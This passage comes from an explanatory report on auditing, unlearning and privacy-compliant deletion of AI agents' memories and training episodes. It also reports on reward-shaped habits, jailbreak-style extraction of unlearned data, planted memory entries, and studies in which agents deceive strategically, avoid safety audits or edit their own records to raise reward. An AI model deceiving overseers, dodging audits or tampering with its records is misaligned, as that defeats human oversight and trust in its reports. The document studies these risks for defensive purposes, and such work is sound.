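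The update also contained changes to the use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem. The rollback removed the changes together, so it couldn't show which ones were responsible. Neither account describes retraining the model with one change left out.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

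OpenAI documented a later case in more detail in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch.

The first clue was that the word appeared mostly under one setting, a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were almost 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

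OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. It compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI could make this comparison only because it could connect individual answers to their scores from each separate reward, rather than just to a total score.

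The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only under that prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, the model's own answers became training examples and reinforced the habit. Removing the original reward would leave those examples in place, much as deleting the lamp rule would leave the lessons built on it.

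OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered out training data with the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it still had the habit. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt that suppressed the habit but left the lesson in the weights.

This is good evidence that the reward favoured the words. It is weaker evidence of how much of the habit the reward caused, because OpenAI reports no retraining run that differed only in that reward. The habit was also unusually easy to search for because it showed up in particular words, whereas a false belief about lamps has no single word that identifies it. Even searching for a word was imprecise, since most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

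A more general approach would calculate how much each training example affects a given answer. Influence functions do this by estimating how the model would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training. In 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues considered that they required too much computation and saw no obvious way to apply them to the weights of complex networks.

### Retraining without the episode

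Once someone knows which episodes to remove, the most direct remedy is to retrain without them. Abdullah X shows that the result can be exact if the original run kept the right log. His program goes back to a checkpoint from before the first deleted example and repeats every later step with the recorded order, seeds and learning rates. It replaces each deleted example with a zero-weight dummy so that the rest of the batch stays the same.

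He tested this on three language models. In the largest test, he removed 5% of the examples from a training run of the 2.8-billion-weight model and compared the result with a separate run from the same checkpoint in which those examples also had zero weight. All 2,775,208,960 of the model's weights matched, as did the optimizer state. The two runs shared most of their code, so an error in that code could have affected both. Each also ran on a single GPU with fixed software, whereas developers usually train large models on many GPUs.

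"The model without the episode" can also mean more than one thing. Abdullah X got different weights when he removed the deleted rows from their batches, or regrouped the remaining examples into new batches. None of these procedures is wrong, but anyone who claims an exact deletion has to specify which one they mean.

The main drawback is the cost. If the deleted examples are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the expected share of training to repeat is about

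m / (m + 1)

where m is the number of deleted examples. One deletion means repeating half the run on average, and twenty mean repeating 95%. In the large test, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. Replay is cheaper when the bad episodes are recent and close together, as they might be if a faulty tool produced them all in one afternoon.

Sharded training, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced as SISA, is meant to limit the retraining that later deletions require. The developer splits the data into separate shards and trains one model on each. In use, the system combines their answers by vote. Deleting an example requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it.

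Suppose an agent has 20,000 episodes in 20 shards of 1,000. If the episodes to delete are spread at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ)

where S is the number of shards and K is the number of deleted episodes. The last column uses Bourtoule and colleagues' formula for a batch of deletions, which also subtracts the deleted episodes.

| Episodes deleted | Shards to retrain | Episodes to train on again |
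|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 20 | 999 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4,519 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 12,810 |
| 60 | 19.1 | 19,019 |

At 60 deletions, or three per shard, sharding saves almost no retraining. This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments, where the advantage disappeared beyond about that ratio. A lesson that rests on five scattered episodes would already affect four or five shards.

The method also divides each shard into slices and saves a checkpoint before adding each slice, so retraining can start partway through. With 20 shards of 50 slices, it made retraining 4.63 times as fast for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number images. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from an already trained model reduced the accuracy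 drop on complex tasks to about 2 points.

Researchers still use the method for image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), but it is less suited to language agents. Twenty models can easily vote on a label, but voting is harder when they may phrase the same command in twenty ways. Every step of a task would also need twenty model calls. Some newer systems that Abdullah X reviews instead keep one base model and confine each part of the data to its own small add-on or prompt.

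Sharding can also fail when an agent learns from its own work. It isolates an episode only if nothing one model learns from that episode reaches the others. When the models act together, they produce new episodes that all of them have influenced. If those episodes become training data, a bad lesson can spread from one shard to the rest, as the goblins spread from one personality into general use. Retraining only the original shard would then leave the lesson in the others.

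### Training the model to forget

Approximate unlearning avoids repeating the original training. Instead, the developer trains the finished model a little further to make it worse at reproducing the unwanted material. One common method reverses the usual training step so that the error on this material grows. Other methods train the model to prefer a different answer, or alter its internal activity when the material comes up.

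Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven such methods on questions about invented authors. They checked whether each method made the model forget the deleted authors, preserved its knowledge of the others, kept outsiders from detecting the deletion, and gave the model's provider evidence of it. No method passed all four tests. Ten failed to preserve enough of the model's other knowledge, and three produced no usable evidence of deletion.

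That evidence is a comparison between the original and the unlearned model. For each answer, Tiwary and colleagues calculate

G = average over tokens of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

where p is the probability that each model gives to a token. If G is clearly higher for the deleted material than for the rest, the provider can show that the training affected the right material. But a high G shows only that the new model finds this text less likely. It doesn't show that every effect of the text has gone.

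Their proposed remedy makes G even less convincing as proof of removal. Where the gap is too small, they train the model to widen it. Then, when a user asks a question, the original model drafts the answer, and the system rejects any draft with a high G. The results for forgetting, leakage and evidence came close to those of a model retrained without the data. But the system only filters the original model's output, and everything that model learned from the deleted text is still in its weights.

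A filter may be enough to stop the agent from acting on a false lesson, but it has to keep working in situations that nobody tested. Deleting a person's data is a stricter aim. Bourtoule and colleagues make a similar distinction between repairing the damage from poisoned data and removing all influence of an example.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) warns that testing a model with single questions can overestimate how much it has forgotten, because the knowledge can reappear after user feedback or earlier conversation. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), researchers have consistently recovered forgotten information by rephrasing questions, translating them or adding prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Abdullah X cites *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) for evidence that further training can sometimes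 quickly restore behaviour that seemed forgotten.

Agents are especially exposed to this. The work on multi-turn interaction also cites a finding that a few examples in the prompt can bring back unlearned knowledge. If someone suppresses a lesson in the weights but leaves its episodes retrievable, the agent may pick it up again from its prompt on the next similar task.

### Removing the records after training

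Some systems deliberately move lessons from external memory into the weights. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that decides separately when an agent should train on its records of a skill and when it can do without them. The training changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaves the base model unchanged.

A skill qualifies for training if the agent already performs it well enough and has enough records, or if the store contains at least two successful demonstrations by a stronger model. The demonstrations let the agent train on skills it can't yet perform. But the threshold counts records, and two records may come from the same episode.

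After training, the system tests each skill on examples it has set aside. It compares the trained model without retrieved records (score W) with the base model using them (score M). The records can leave the retrieval store only if the skill contributed valid training examples and

W − M ≥ δ and W > α

The margin δ sets how far the trained model may score below the base model, or how far above it the trained model must score, and α is a minimum score. Without α, a skill could pass because both models were bad at it.

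Yang and colleagues tested this rule on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They started with 600 records covering five skills, and three of the skills passed. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

| Rule for removing records | Records still retrievable | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove none | 600 | 71.1 |
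| Remove after a passed test | 269 | 70.9 |
| Remove the same number at random | 269 | 67.6 |
| Remove straight after training | 13 | 66.8 |

The tested rule therefore removed more than half the records with little or no loss. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from keeping every record was −0.6 to 0.2 points. This interval covers variation between questions but not between training runs, because all four conditions used the same trained model.

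Across six benchmarks, the full system scored 3.1 to 8.4 points above the same memory with an untrained model. It also did better than the trained model without retrieval, scoring 90.3% against 85.1% on ALFWorld. The records were still useful after training, so the system has to test each skill separately.

The evidence for releasing an individual skill's records can be very thin. In one example, the trained model first answered 2 of 5 test questions correctly, against 4 of 5 for the base model with records, so the system kept the records. After another round of training, the trained model scored 3 and the base model 2, and the system released the records. A model with a true success rate of 40% would get at least 3 of 5 right almost a third of the time. The base model's score had also dropped although its weights had not changed, so the comparison depended partly on something other than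 what the agent had learned.

Passing the test also doesn't mean that the lesson is true. The test takes its correct answers from successful runs, and some successes are flukes, as Song and colleagues found on WebArena. For interactive tasks, the test only checks whether the model repeats a recorded action, not whether it completes the task, so a model that had learned a bad habit from its records could pass.

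In these experiments, Yang and colleagues archived the released records instead of deleting them. An auditor with access to the archive loses little, but the agent can no longer check its behaviour against the original runs. Yang and colleagues also warn that removing a record from retrieval doesn't erase its effect on the weights.

Deleting the archive would be much more damaging. An auditor could still observe what the model does, but could not look for a log, like the pencil run, that contradicts the lesson. Nobody could repeat the release test, because the base model needs the records to produce its score. If the adapter turned out to be faulty, a developer who removed it would have no archived records to return to the agent, and would lose the only remaining copy of the adapter's sound lessons.

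Retraining similarly depends on keeping records. Abdullah X's method can leave out an episode whose text no longer exists, since it needs only an identifier to mark the gap, but it needs the text of every other episode that it trains on again. A developer who deletes a whole set of records after the model has learned from them can therefore no longer retrain it on all of them except the bad one.

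## What do privacy law and deletion requests allow the record to keep?

Deleting an episode can make a lesson impossible to check, yet the law may require the deletion. An auditor would like a complete record of every episode for as long as anyone uses the lessons drawn from it. European data protection law allows organisations to keep only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as that purpose requires. It makes exceptions for some records, and the EU's law on AI will require certain logs. Legislators did not write these rules for agents' lessons, so how they apply to lessons is a matter of interpretation.

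### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, covers information about an identified or identifiable person. The lamp and pencil runs took place in a simulator and contain no such information, so the GDPR does not limit how long a developer may keep them. An episode in which an agent books a hotel or answers a customer's email almost always contains personal information. The GDPR's duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

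Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a controller must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation limits the data to what is necessary for those purposes. Storage limitation allows the controller to keep it in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require, though it may be kept longer for public-interest archives, research and statistics. The controller must also be able to show that it follows these principles, which requires keeping some records.

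The GDPR doesn't set retention periods in days or months, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission points out in *How long should personal data be held*, so the controller has to set its own. The controller must also delete data once the purpose has ended, without waiting for a request, according to *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing.

The purpose of keeping an episode could be to test a lesson that rests on it, which would justify keeping only the fields needed for that test, and only while the agent still uses the lesson. Keeping episodes in case someone needs to check a lesson one day is a weaker purpose, because it would justify keeping every field of every episode forever. This is an interpretation, and a regulator might reject it.

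Article 17 gives people a right to erasure "without undue delay". The right applies on particular grounds, for example when the data is no longer necessary, when the person withdraws consent and the controller has no other legal basis, or when the use was unlawful. The controller may refuse as far as it needs the data for one of these reasons:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation under EU or national law, or a task in the public interest
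- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair them
- legal claims.

Each exception covers only what is necessary for its own purpose. On a natural reading, a company that keeps a customer's episode to defend a lawsuit is not allowed to continue giving it to the lesson writer.

### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Most coding assistants and shopping agents fall outside this class.

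| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system or market it under their name | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployers, who use the system in their work | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

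Under Article 19 of the EU AI Act, the logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, so a provider of another kind of system might comply without recording which version of a lesson the agent retrieved. But if a new lesson changed how an agent ranks job applicants, a regulator could argue that this was a substantial modification and that the logs should reveal it, though the Act doesn't settle whether that is right.

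The duties have not yet begun. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is also an open question whether a lesson that an agent writes for itself can change its "design".

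The GDPR and the AI Act can conflict over deletion requests. Suppose that in 2028 a rejected job applicant asks a company to erase her data, two months after a hiring agent assessed her. The GDPR lets the company keep data that another law requires it to keep, and the AI Act requires it to keep logs for six months unless data protection law provides otherwise, so each law refers to the other. Neither law explicitly states the outcome, but a reasonable reading is that the company keeps the required log entries for the remaining four months, blocks the agent from using them, and erases her data from the agent's memory immediately.

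### A court order that stopped deletion

A court can also suspend deletion. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and sought ChatGPT's past answers as evidence. On 13 May 2025, a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order expressly included logs that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete.

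According to OpenAI, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of its models through its API. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers with an agreement that OpenAI would keep none of their data. The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving new logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

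The order did not decide any question of European law. Under the GDPR, the exception for legal claims might justify keeping such logs, but the exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member-state law. The case shows developers that a 30-day deletion policy protects people only if no court orders the data kept, and that data the system never stored can't be preserved.

### One deletion, step by step

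*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory of the same name for coding agents, designed with deletion in mind. A language model reads each session and proposes facts, and a program with fixed rules selects which ones to store. The program ranks user messages, tool results and code changes as the most trusted sources, followed by documents and then the agent's own statements. In the paper's example, the memory tracks which database a payments service uses.

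| Day | Source | Statement | Rule the program applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Introduce: store it as the current value |
| 3 | README file | Postgres 12 | Dispute: keep it for audit, never show it to the agent |
| 5 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Restate: add this message as another source |
| 9 | Migration log | PostgreSQL 16 | Supersede: end the old value and start a new one |
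| 12 | User | "forget the database" | Delete |

The remaining write rule, hold, keeps an untrusted statement unconfirmed when the memory has no current value. It would have applied if the agent had guessed the database before anyone stated it.

The deletion on day 12 has four steps:

1. The system finds the affected fact. If the request comes with identifiers of the events that stated the fact, the system uses them. Otherwise a language model matches the description to the list of stored facts, and the program adds any fact that the description names outright.
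2. The program erases every value recorded up to that point, including PostgreSQL 14 and the disputed entry from the README.
3. It leaves a tombstone, which shows that someone deleted the fact but not what its value was.
4. In a version called LEDGER+EP, which also stores raw conversation turns, the program scrubs those turns. It removes every event behind an erased value, every turn that mentions one, and every earlier turn that names the deleted fact. It also removes the agent's earlier messages and tool calls that name the payments service. It then blocks the removed events, so that a restart after a crash can't read them in again.

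If someone asks on day 13 which database the service uses, the memory returns no value and gives the user's deletion as the reason. It does the same for a question about day 6, which it could have answered before the deletion. If the user later states a database again, the program stores it as a new fact.

Islam and colleagues tested requests that only described the fact. In every evaluated probe, LEDGER and LEDGER+EP kept deleted values out of the evidence they sent to the answering model. A system that sent the whole history included a deleted value in 46 probes, and the final answer repeated it in 4 of them. A transcript search sent a deleted value in 39 probes, and no answer repeated it. Mem0, a widely used memory system, sent one in 18 probes, and the answer repeated it in 17. A test that checked only answers would therefore have passed the transcript search, even though the search had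 sent deleted values to the model's provider.

The comparison favours LEDGER, because the others, as configured, could delete only by event identifier. The perfect score also comes from only four to seven deletions in each of five synthetic workloads. If there were 30 in total, a true failure rate of nearly 10% would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. Islam and colleagues wrote both the system and the workloads, whose sentences come from templates.

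Even in this design, a raw turn can survive if the language model missed the value in it and the turn mentions neither the deleted fact nor an erased value. Deletion also leaves earlier snapshots, cached model responses and run logs untouched. In the experiments, the software saved a snapshot after every checkpoint and cached every model response on disk, so copies of deleted values could remain in both.

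Scrubbing also makes the auditor's job harder. In simulations covering 540 days, it removed 43 to 80 more turns per workload than the transcript store lost, and Islam and colleagues didn't measure how much useful information was lost with them. In the database example, the migration log from day 9 is gone, so if the agent had chosen a command for PostgreSQL 16 on day 10, nobody could use this memory to find out why.

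### Do other systems forget when asked?

Most memory systems don't have such a procedure. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, and a model that received the full conversation, on 50 long synthetic dialogues containing 135 requests to forget something. Each dialogue had a control version with small talk in place of the requests, so a system got credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall that fact without the request. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6-Luna as the underlying model.

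| System | Recalled without a request | Forgot on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 84.4% | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |
| Simple transcript search | 75.9% | 14.7% | 67.3% | 12.9% |
| LangMem | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| Mem0 | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
| A-MEM | 80.4% | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LightMem | 92.9% | 17.9% | 88.0% | 18.0% |
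| SimpleMem | 93.3% | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% |

The extraction tests used indirect questions, role play, a jailbreak prompt, yes-or-no guesses and questions that combined several facts. A request passed only if the system answered every related question correctly and preserved three unrelated facts. The best result across three underlying models was 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%).

This standard is strict. A system with an independent 90% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly would pass only 35% of requests. But the separate scores are also low, and the systems' designs explain much of the failure. The simple search has no way to delete, so it stores "forget my address" as another message beside the address. SimpleMem never edits its notes after writing them, and LightMem updates its memory only when it is offline. The benchmark tested what happens when a user simply asks the system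 to forget something, and these systems might do better if a developer connected such requests to a separate deletion function.

Some systems lost facts they should have kept. LangMem deleted a street address that no request had mentioned. Its score for keeping unrelated facts probably exaggerates the problem, because a fact counted as kept only if the system could recall it in the control version, and LangMem's recall there was poor. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was given the full conversation, it forgot 53.6% of target facts but kept only 46.0% of unrelated ones. In 66 of its 81 failures to keep a fact, it gave a blanket reply that it didn't have the information. That may look like forgetting to a user, even though the information is still in the record.

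Requests to replace a fact with a new value seemed to work much better, but the old value stayed in memory. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. No system resisted more than 30.5% of attempts to extract the old value. An agent can therefore follow the corrected lesson while still storing the information the user wanted removed.

Much of the difficulty with deletion comes from copies, which can remain after the original is gone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted invented secrets in chat histories and had a model summarise the key facts. With one of the two models tested, they could recover the secret in 21% of cases, both before any deletion and after deleting only the original messages. Rewriting the summary from cleaned messages, removing the secret from every copy,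 and replacing it everywhere with a redaction marker each brought the rate to zero. This part of the study used only 50 histories, and it searched for the exact secret, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

An agent in the middle of a task has still more copies. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting the stored record made no difference, because the value survived in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache. A method that used provenance to find and redo the affected steps removed the value as completely as a full restart did, while recomputing 133 tokens instead of 1,235. Provenance can therefore serve privacy as well as audit, because a system has to find copies before it can delete them. But provenance links also reveal whose episodes influenced what, so they need their own deletion rules.

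### May a lesson outlive the episode behind it?

Suppose a travel agent learns from one customer's trip that she uses a wheelchair and that hotels' claims of step-free access need checking by phone. She then asks the company to erase her data. The note about her wheelchair is plainly personal data, but it is less clear whether the advice about phoning hotels is too.

The argument for keeping the advice is that it doesn't identify her. The GDPR covers only personal data, and withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. The AI Act has a comparable rule for people who take part in real-world tests of high-risk systems. They can leave at any time and have their personal data deleted, but leaving doesn't affect activities already carried out (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). By analogy, a lesson the agent has already written could stay, though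 the analogy is imperfect because the lesson continues to affect what the agent does after the person has withdrawn.

The argument for deleting the advice is that a lesson can reveal the episode it came from. If the company had only one customer with a wheelchair that month, a colleague could guess where the advice came from. A person may also want an agent to forget a conclusion that she never stated. Xie and colleagues included such requests in their benchmark and note that deleting inferences is a recognised difficulty in data protection law. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise says that forgetting must cover derived rules and skills.

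*Stashbird* (2026) describes a compromise in which the memory treats a deleted episode like any other withdrawn source. The advice about phoning hotels would survive only if another customer's trip also supported it. One weakness is that an entity, such as a person or place, stays in the graph as a bare connecting point if it has no remaining support but still has neighbours. If that entity is the customer, her identifier might itself be personal data.

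Counting the remaining sources is also not enough, because they have to justify the lesson, and a model may be able to write it again even if they don't. Deletion can even make a false lesson look better. If a person could demand the erasure of the pencil run, that would remove the log that refutes the lamp rule and leave the runs that seem to support it. Before deleting an episode, a system should therefore look for the lessons that the episode contradicts as well as those it supports.

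When a lesson is also in the model's weights, *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing the information from the weights and the stored memory together, because information left in one can restore it in the other.

### What an auditor can still do after a deletion

Some designs hide items instead of deleting them. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps every version of a memory but leaves outdated ones out of normal searches. Like quarantine, this is useful for audits but doesn't satisfy a valid request for erasure. The techniques below remove or disguise the content.

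| Technique | What an auditor can still do | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction at capture | Follow the order of events and actions | Any test that depends on the missing fields |
| Pseudonyms | Link one person's episodes and test most lessons | Checks that depend on who the person was |
| Destroying a per-person key | Confirm that an entry existed and that nobody altered it | The ability to read or replay the episode |
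| Hash of deleted content | Confirm that a surviving copy is genuine | Everything else, if no copy survives |
| Tombstone | Tell a deletion from a gap in the log | Any test of whether the lesson is true |

Redaction at capture removes fields before the system stores them. It is the only technique here that would have kept personal details out of reach of an order like the one against OpenAI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends redacting individual fields when a developer can't lawfully or safely keep a complete trace, which can happen with passwords as well as personal details. But if the agent chose a hotel because of a customer's disability and the record omits the disability, a reviewer may think the choice was a mistake.

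Pseudonyms replace a name with a code, such as "customer 7", and a separate table links the codes to the names. They preserve the most evidence. An auditor can still see that three episodes involved one person, which matters when a lesson is supposed to rest on three independent cases. But the data remains personal for anyone who can use the table, and destroying the table may not make it anonymous, because an unusual itinerary can identify someone without a name.

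A per-person key allows deletion without touching the log. The system encrypts each of a person's episodes x with her key k, then builds the hash chain from the encrypted text:

cᵢ = Encrypt(k, xᵢ)

hᵢ = H(cᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If the system destroys the key k, nobody can read the episodes, but the encrypted text is unchanged and the chain still verifies. The method fails if a backup of k survives or if the system has copied the content into an unencrypted lesson. An episode that involves two people is harder to handle because each person's details need a separate key. Whether unreadable data counts as erased under Article 17 is again a matter of interpretation.

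A hash of deleted content can settle a later dispute. If a customer produces her own copy of a conversation, the auditor can hash it and compare the result with the stored hash. But a plain hash doesn't hide a short or predictable value. There are ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tests a billion a second would find the right one within ten seconds. Mixing a secret random key into the hash prevents such guessing, but the auditor can no longer check a copy against the hash once the system destroys the key.

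Tombstones keep the least content, but without one, an auditor who finds a lesson with no source can't tell whether the lesson writer invented it or someone deleted its episode. The wording needs care, because a tombstone labelled "HIV medication" discloses almost everything the deletion was meant to remove. SurrealDB, a database company, describes a purge function that may record who made a deletion request and when, but never stores the text of the request. According to its documentation, the purge does not erase traces of the agent's decisions, searches and responses, which have their own retention periods.

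An auditor can avoid some of these losses by testing a lesson while its episodes still exist. If an episode will expire in 30 days, the system can check the lessons that depend on it before then and store only the result, such as "one run contradicts this rule because the task continued with the lamp lit". This result can be free of personal data and still stop an agent from using the lesson. Later readers have to trust whoever made the check, since they can no longer repeat it.

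## Which records are unsafe to keep or reuse, and what is lost by thinning them?

An episode that is legal to keep can still be dangerous, because it may contain a password or make the agent less safe on later tasks. Deleting such episodes destroys evidence, so the main safeguard is to keep them where auditors can read them but the agent can't. Thinning the record to save space also destroys evidence, and if only a few episodes contradict a lesson, a developer can easily discard them all.

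### DeChant's four principles

DeChant argues that an agent's memory of its own past can make it both easier to oversee and more dangerous. Nobody can watch everything an agent does, so people need records to find out what it did and why. Developers can also control what an agent knows by withholding those records from it. An agent with internet access can look up facts and skills that its developers left out of its training, but it can't look up its own history.

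The same memory could help an agent deceive people, because a complicated deception requires remembering what one has done and what one has told others. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is only a crude form of memory, so this is indirect evidence. An agent might also learn when safety audits take place and avoid them, or reuse an episode it had misunderstood. For example, a household robot that once saw its owner fetch sugar from a neighbour's flat might go in and take some itself, unaware that the owner had asked first.

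DeChant proposes four principles, and later work bears on each of them:

1. People should be able to interpret memories accurately. Most of the lessons in the studies above are plain text, but readable text can still be false, as the lamp rule was.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories. As Xie and colleagues found, memory systems often fail to forget something when a user asks.
3. Memories should have a format that people can detach from the rest of the system. A file meets this condition, but a lesson trained into the model's weights doesn't.
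4. Agents should not be able to edit their memories. DeChant's concern is that an agent whose reward depends on its own report could raise the reward by changing the record.

The fourth principle is too strict if it covers lessons as well as episodes, because an agent could not then correct a false lesson. A more workable version lets the agent revise its lessons but not the episodes behind them.

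### Secrets and dangerous content

Passwords and access keys can enter a record without anyone typing them into a prompt. *SlotGuard* (2026) reports a case from real session logs in which an agent, while debugging, listed the programs running on a machine. One line contained the command that had started an experiment, including an access key. The key was a fallback value inside a longer expression, which simple scanners easily miss. SlotGuard replaces such keys with invented ones in the same format before the transcript goes to the model's provider, so a reader can still see that the command used a key.

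Printed output is a common source of leaks. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills and found security issues in 520 (3.1%). Debugging statements accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerability patterns, because agent software passes whatever a program prints to the model. If a debugging line prints a password, the agent can then repeat it.

People also paste secrets into their requests. The *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) contains 230,935 stored sessions, and 1,059 of them (0.46%) had a credential in the prompt. The count doesn't include tool output, and the users were doing security work, so the rate for other agents could be quite different.

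Pattern-based scanners find only the formats someone has listed. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, reports that a planted token survived in all ten test runs because its format was not on the scanner's list. After repairing the test, the researchers found that the scanner removed all 14 planted credentials every time. They also withdrew an earlier claim of perfect detection because the scenarios behind it had never tested redaction. A later paper on the same system, *NovaFabric* (2026), lists the scanner's known blind spots, including passwords, database connection strings and personal data in general. The perfect score on the repaired test therefore applies only to formats the scanner recognises, and the system needs a separate masking step for the rest.

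An unredacted log is more dangerous if the agent can read it. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a user asks an agent an ordinary troubleshooting question about which tool calls it has made recently. The agent reads its log and repeats the credentials recorded during earlier calls.

Some legitimate work also produces dangerous technical information. According to *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), the logs of agents that test computer systems for weaknesses may describe vulnerabilities that an attacker could still exploit. An auditor may need to know that the agent found a weakness and whom it told, but seldom needs to know how to exploit it. The system can keep those details in a separate file that fewer people can open.

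### Planted and corrupted entries

Someone can plant a false episode or lesson in an agent's memory, and a faulty program can corrupt a true one. Either record may have no effect until the agent retrieves it for another task, perhaps weeks later.

Checking entries one at a time may not reveal the danger. DeChant points out that enough examples in a prompt can override a model's safeguards, and suggests that a group of recalled episodes could do the same. An attacker might assemble such a group, or the agent's own search might retrieve one by accident. An investigator would then need to know which entries the agent received together and who or what wrote each one.

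### When harmless experience makes an agent less safe

An agent can also become less safe after learning only from harmless tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. The agents learned from harmless tasks on working copies of websites or in a simulated household. They stored what they learned with Agent Workflow Memory, and the models' weights did not change. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agents harmful tasks, with three retrieved lessons at each step. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the agents behaved unsafely, before and after learning.

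| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
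| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 points. Longer prompts don't explain the increase. In a second experiment, with a memory that grew during use, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. Across five models and two benchmarks, the lessons raised the rate by 2.6 to 16 points, while the extra instructions changed it by no more than 3.3 points in either direction.

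The researchers also read the cases where lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the lessons described how to complete a task but not when to refuse one. Some involved an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something in a house. Others were general routines, such as opening a container and putting an object inside.

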